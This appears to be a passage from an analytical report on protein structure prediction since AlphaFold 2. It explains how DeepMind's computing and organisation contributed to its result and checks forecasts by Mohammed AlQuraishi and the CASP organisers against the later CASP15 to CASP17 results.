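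Computing power mattered least at the prediction stage. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the team used between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days per protein at CASP14. AlQuraishi called this "an insane amount" and could not explain it from the little he knew of the method. The total was high partly because DeepMind ran the network repeatedly on different samples of each alignment. After CASP14, the team found that a single run was almost as accurate and eight times faster, which cut the time for a protein of 2,500 residues from 18 hours to about two.

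DeepMind had little advantage in data. BFD, its largest sequence database, was public, and several other CASP14 teams used it. BFD drew on collections from 2017, and DeepMind's other sequence databases dated from 2018, except for one from early 2020. A rival could have assembled most of AlphaFold 2's training material by the end of 2018.

Two commentators who read the paper in the month it came out disagreed about how much AlphaFold 2's success depended on computing power. The Oxford student, writing on Blopig, was disappointed to find no new insight into proteins and attributed the success mainly to superb engineering and access to computing. The student argued that each detail of the network must have gone through many cycles of trial and error, which no university group could have paid for. AlQuraishi had expected brute force and found almost the opposite. He admired how carefully the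 team had avoided unnecessary computing, for example by training on fragments of 256 residues instead of whole proteins. He also thought the paper was full of conceptual innovations that had nothing to do with computing power.

Both regard the engineering as exceptional, and they differ mainly over the resources that went into the designs DeepMind tried and abandoned, which the company did not publish. OpenFold's training runs suggest that DeepMind could have needed a lot of them. When Ahdritz and colleagues followed DeepMind's original recipe in five separate runs, two improved quickly, two improved late and one never did. The slow runs stayed at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps and then jumped above 0.8. A group with enough computing for only one run might have abandoned a correct design. After Ahdritz and colleagues changed how the training caps large errors, all 15 later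 runs succeeded. They could not determine whether the problem came from AlphaFold 2's recipe or their own code.

How quickly others followed is also ambiguous evidence. Baker's laboratory released RoseTTAFold in the summer of 2021, about eight months after the CASP14 conference, and reported accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's. RoseTTAFold processes the alignment, the pair table and a three-dimensional structure at the same time, and a 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, places it in the same family as AlphaFold 2. Its designers knew from DeepMind's talk that such a system could work and roughly what it contained. Their success shows that a university laboratory could build one, but not that it would soon have had the idea without DeepMind's example.

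AlQuraishi objected to judging academic progress by RoseTTAFold. He preferred to compare the Baker laboratory's CASP14 entry with its CASP13 entry, though he said even that gain owed much to AlphaFold 1. Soon after CASP14, he guessed that academics would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2, while a friend guessed two. After reading the paper, he settled on at least five or six. That puts an academic equivalent at about 2026, which is also when a line through the gains from CASP10 to CASP12 reaches a score of 90. The agreement may be a coincidence, and no one can test his estimate, because DeepMind's publication changed what everyone else was working on.

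### DeepMind's team and its setbacks

DeepMind's team had grown from about ten people in 2018, and the 2021 paper has 34 authors, all but one at the company. AlQuraishi attributed DeepMind's success first to the particular people, and thought a different team at the company would probably have produced a different result. Next he credited the organisation, which he ranked above its resources. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties, had mastered their specialities and stayed for years, whereas university laboratories constantly lose trained students and postdocs. They also worked towards one result. The team's CASP14 abstract named 18 joint first authors, which would be hard to imagine in a university, where careers depend on individual credit.

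According to the AlphaFold team's account of CASP14, one researcher at a time ran the system, on a weekly rota, and an automatic test of the whole system ran every day to catch any loss of accuracy. When a prediction looked doubtful, the team looked for an immediate fix and also studied the failure so that the system could handle similar cases without help.

The largest setback was with an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues, which CASP had also released as nine separate parts. For some parts, the AlphaFold team found very few known relatives when it searched with the part alone, and many more when it searched with the whole sequence. But the team had trained the network on fragments of 256 residues, and it performed poorly on a chain that long. In its model of the whole protein, one part was almost completely unfolded. The team called this failure long-chain collapse.

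Jumper and colleagues worked around the problem by predicting the parts with alignments cut from the full search and using some of those models as templates for the whole chain. The submitted models of the nine parts averaged a GDT_TS of 85.4, compared with the 67.4 they would have averaged if the original method had predicted each part separately. The team then trained the network further on fragments of 384 residues and had the improved version ready in time for the later targets. It averaged 86.5 without any manual work. These scores weren't available during the round, so the team relied on the network's estimates of its own accuracy.

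Less is public about the two years before CASP14. A remark John Jumper made to the New Statesman suggests that the size of the gains in that period surprised the team too. AlQuraishi expected outsiders to hear about one polished result and little about the approaches DeepMind had tried along the way. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether the team had planned for a score of 90 or reached it sooner than it expected.

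His organisational explanation also has a limit. DeepMind was organised in much the same way in 2018, when its lead over the other groups was far smaller. Its organisation may explain how the team could try and combine so many ideas within two years, but a forecaster who understood it perfectly in 2019 would still not have known that the ideas would work. Hassabis said that DeepMind looked for problems with clear objectives and measures, and CASP had provided both since 1994.

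## How forecasts made after CASP14 have turned out

In 2022, AlQuraishi expected further progress to be harder. "The low-hanging fruit has been picked," he says in *After AlphaFold*, Nature's report on the CASP15 results. He had published more specific forecasts in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* in December 2020, and the CASP organisers have included their expectations in each overview since. Comparing these forecasts with the results of later rounds can show whether forecasters misjudged the field only before AlphaFold 2 or continued to misjudge it afterwards.

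### Protein complexes

AlQuraishi predicted that going from single chains to complexes would be easier than getting single chains right had been. DeepMind had named complexes as its next target, and he thought most of the intellectual work was done. The one obstacle he saw was that experimentalists had determined perhaps a tenth as many complexes as single chains. He wrote that this might prove serious but that he "wouldn't bet on it", partly because domains within one chain pack together much as separate chains do, so a network could learn from them too. In October 2021, Kryshtafovych and colleagues called complexes the next barrier "likely to be surmounted", although CASP14 had brought little progress on them.

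The gain came within one round. Assessors judge a complex mainly by the contacts between its chains, using the interface contact score:

ICS = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's contacts that are real, and R is the share of the real contacts that the model contains. If a real interface has 50 contacts and a model has 60, of which 40 are real, P is 67%, R is 80% and the ICS is 0.73. In their overview of CASP15, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the proportion of complexes with a high-quality model rose from less than 10% in 2020 to more than 60% in 2022, whether high quality meant a P above 0.8 or an R above 0.8.

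Classical docking programs fit together chains that have already folded, so they fail when two chains wind around each other as they fold. The new methods predicted all the chains at once. Most of the leading groups used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 whose training included complexes, and ran it many more times than the default. DeepMind did not enter. The groups that improved on its software did so mostly by sampling more and using better alignments, which fits AlQuraishi's view that predicting complexes had become an engineering problem.

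Two years later, progress had slowed. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), an overview of CASP16, reports a median ICS of about 0.8 for the best models. That was a little higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier. Nobody has measured the limit that experimental error sets, though the organisers think it is higher than 0.8. AlQuraishi was right that predictions of complexes would improve quickly. Single chains had taken 26 years from CASP1, but work on complexes started from a network that already worked for single chains. The shortage of data that he discounted may explain why complexes have not caught up.

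Complexes of antibodies with their targets remain the clearest weakness. Co-evolution gives little help because an antibody and its target have not evolved together for long. CASP15 had eight immune complexes. Two resembled known structures, three had best scores of only 0.12, 0.30 and 0.45, and a few groups modelled the other three well. At CASP16, scores were again poor for three out of eight. The best group combined AlphaFold with a physics-based docking program, so the older approach was still of some use, although the organisers could not tell how much it contributed to the group's success.

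Developers claim faster progress than CASP has recorded. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*, a Turkish news report, cites a company's claim that its new model, NovaAtom-Lite, had a 79% success rate on antibody complexes, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. The company ran the test itself, and CASP was set up to check such results.

### Drug-like molecules and RNA

AlQuraishi was more cautious about predicting how the small molecules used in drug design fit into proteins. Their chemistry is more varied than that of proteins, and companies own much of the data. He thought DeepMind would make a serious attempt but "almost certainly" could not solve the problem in full generality.

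At CASP15 traditional methods still beat deep learning at placing small molecules in proteins. By CASP16 DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which predicts proteins together with nucleic acids and small molecules. The organisers ran it as a control, and it outperformed every entrant on sets of complexes supplied by two drug companies. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, roughly the accuracy a chemist needs, so about half of its predictions were good enough to use. The mean error was nearly 2 ångströms because some predictions failed badly.

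These were easy cases. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the databank held similar molecules already bound to some of them. The organisers cite a separate benchmark in which such methods did much worse on new kinds of complex. Entrants also did badly at predicting how strongly a molecule binds. Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between predicted and measured rankings, was 0.42, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not help. AlQuraishi's forecast has held so far, but almost any failure would mean that methods fall short of "full generality". He was less accurate about DeepMind's work, which he expected to appear in specialised journals or stay out of public view. DeepMind put AlphaFold 3 on a public server.

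In 2022 the organisers added RNA, a chain of nucleotides that also folds, hoping that the success with proteins would carry over, but so far it has not. Deep learning did worse than traditional methods on 12 targets in 2022 and no better on 42 in 2024, when almost every model was poor unless the databank held a related structure. On one target, the closest model had nearly all the standard base pairs right but none of the six irregular ones, which help give the molecule its particular shape. In its announcement of the 2026 round, CASP (2026) says that a later contest on the data science site Kaggle led to the same conclusion, despite claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

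### Has crystallography declined?

AlQuraishi expected AlphaFold 2 to help crystallographers at first, through molecular replacement. He thought such models would begin to undercut crystallography after three to five years, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, because many biological questions need an accuracy of only 3 or 4 ångströms. He expected cryo-electron microscopy to do better, since it was increasingly used for large complexes. He also expected drug discovery to need crystal structures for longer.

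The number of new crystal structures in the Protein Data Bank each year would be a direct measure of demand for them, and CASP's target lists are a weak substitute. Crystallographers supplied 42 of 52 CASP structures (81%) in 2020 and 48 of 101 (48%) in 2024, while cryo-electron microscopists went from seven to 49. The organisers had also widened the contest to include more large complexes and RNA, which suit cryo-electron microscopy. The lists fit the forecast that cryo-electron microscopy had better prospects than crystallography, but they do not show whether demand for crystal structures has fallen.

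Other evidence suggests that prediction can increase the demand for experiments. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) concludes that AlphaFold 2 had "emphasized the need" for experiments instead of replacing them. Developers now want experimental structures to train their models. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine the structures of 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules in five years, nearly three times the total number of structures in the databank in 2020. If it comes close, AlphaFold's successors will have increased experimental work on drug targets. AlQuraishi had made an exception for drug discovery, but his reason was that the models were not accurate enough for it.

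### Folding and changes of shape

AlQuraishi did not expect DeepMind to make progress on the folding process comparable to AlphaFold 2 in under five years, because there was almost no experimental data to test such a method against. He also guessed that DeepMind's managers would see little point in paying for the work once the company had declared protein folding solved. He noted that DeepMind had proved him wrong before. The five years ended in December 2025 without a comparable result at CASP, but CASP does not score folding pathways. The lack of data would also make a breakthrough hard to recognise.

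CASP does test an easier problem, predicting the different shapes that one finished protein can take. AlQuraishi had left open whether this problem, unlike complexes, still needed a scientific advance. The CASP15 organisers saw encouraging results, including a change of shape caused by a single mutation, and wrote that they expected "substantial advances" in the next round. At CASP16 the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets, and only one of these included an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. In another test, entrants had to describe the range of positions of a flexible six-residue link, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement. The two rounds used different targets, so the results may not have worsened, but they did not show the advance the organisers expected.

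### From "major gains" to a plateau

The organisers ended their CASP15 overview, published in November 2023, by looking forward to "further major gains" in 2024. In their next overview they wrote that things "seem to have stalled". Small molecules were the exception. Predictions of single chains had also hardly improved, probably because the models were already as close to experiment as the experiments allowed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' paper on single chains, reports that entrants missed no folds.

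Kryshtafovych and colleagues then forecast again, seeing "strong grounds" for expecting further progress soon, some of it by CASP17, from more training data, better algorithms, and combining deep learning with physics. They predicted no scores, but the mechanisms they named can be checked in later rounds.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had ranked first in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their models, which resembles the sampling and selection that won in 2022 and 2024. But the information came from the supercomputing centre, and the article gives only rankings.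 Rankings cannot show whether the plateau has ended, because a group can come first on immune complexes while getting most of them wrong.

Even the full scores will be hard to compare with those of 2024. The organisers chose the 2026 categories for their difficulty, asking for immune complexes, viral and membrane proteins, very large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives, so average scores could fall even if the methods improve.

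### Optimism, caution and training data

| Forecast | Made | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi: complexes easier than single chains had been | December 2020 | high-quality models up from under 10% to over 60% in one round, then a slowdown | right about the speed |
| AlQuraishi: scarce data on complexes probably no serious obstacle | December 2020 | median ICS of about 0.8, probably short of experiment | unclear |
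| AlQuraishi: demand for crystallography starts to fall after three to five years | December 2020 | smaller share of CASP targets, but no smaller number | undecided |
| AlQuraishi: no comparable leap by DeepMind on the folding process in under five years | December 2020 | no such leap at CASP, which does not test it | held |
| AlQuraishi: small molecules not solved in full generality | December 2020 | about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions adequate on easy targets | held |
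| CASP organisers: complexes the next barrier to fall | October 2021 | as in the first row | largely right |
| CASP organisers: substantial advances on alternative shapes in 2024 | November 2023 | one accurate model of an unknown shape | too optimistic |
| CASP organisers: further major gains in 2024 | November 2023 | gains on small molecules, little elsewhere | too optimistic |
| CASP organisers: further progress, some by 2026 | late 2025 | rankings only | open |

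Forecasts made before 2020 were too cautious, and those since then that were clearly wrong have been too optimistic. Forecasters may have made both errors by expecting the next round to resemble the last one or two. AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate averaged a large gain with smaller ones, while the organisers wrote in 2023 after large gains in two successive rounds. The organisers also had reason to encourage the groups that would enter the next contest, and may not have meant the hopeful last line of their overview as a forecast.

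The sample is far too small to show a change from caution to optimism. Both misses come from one paper, so they count as little more than a single observation. Even if they were independent, two errors would be in the same direction half the time by chance. None of the forecasts came with a probability or a score, and "easier" and "major" leave a lot of room for judgment. The successes are weak evidence too. If a hard problem has a one in ten chance of being solved in any five years, someone who always says "not within five years" will be right nine times out of ten without knowing anything about the problem.

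Accuracy seems to increase with the amount of training data. Single chains have the most data and the best results, complexes come second on both, and RNA, with only 116 new RNA-only structures in 2024, is far behind. The organisers consider scarce data the likelier reason for the failures on RNA, though they grant that its chemistry may be harder to learn. The number of structures cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenFold needed surprisingly few when it had good alignments. The lowest-scoring single chain at CASP15 came from a fast-evolving family found only in aphids, and the family's sequences were available only on a specialised website. Some researchers had hoped that language models would remove the dependence on alignments, because they learn from huge numbers of sequences and need no alignment for each new protein. The Decoder reports that they finished well behind AlphaFold.

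The forecasters' errors are less closely related to the amount of data available. AlQuraishi's most cautious forecasts, on the folding process and small molecules, were based on the scarcity of data and have held up best. The organisers based their forecast about alternative shapes on the many new methods then appearing in preprints, although they noted in the same paper that there were few experimental data. OpenBind should provide a better test of whether data is the main limit. If it is, predictions for new drug-like molecules should improve much faster over the next few rounds than predictions for RNA, whose structures are still expensive to determine.
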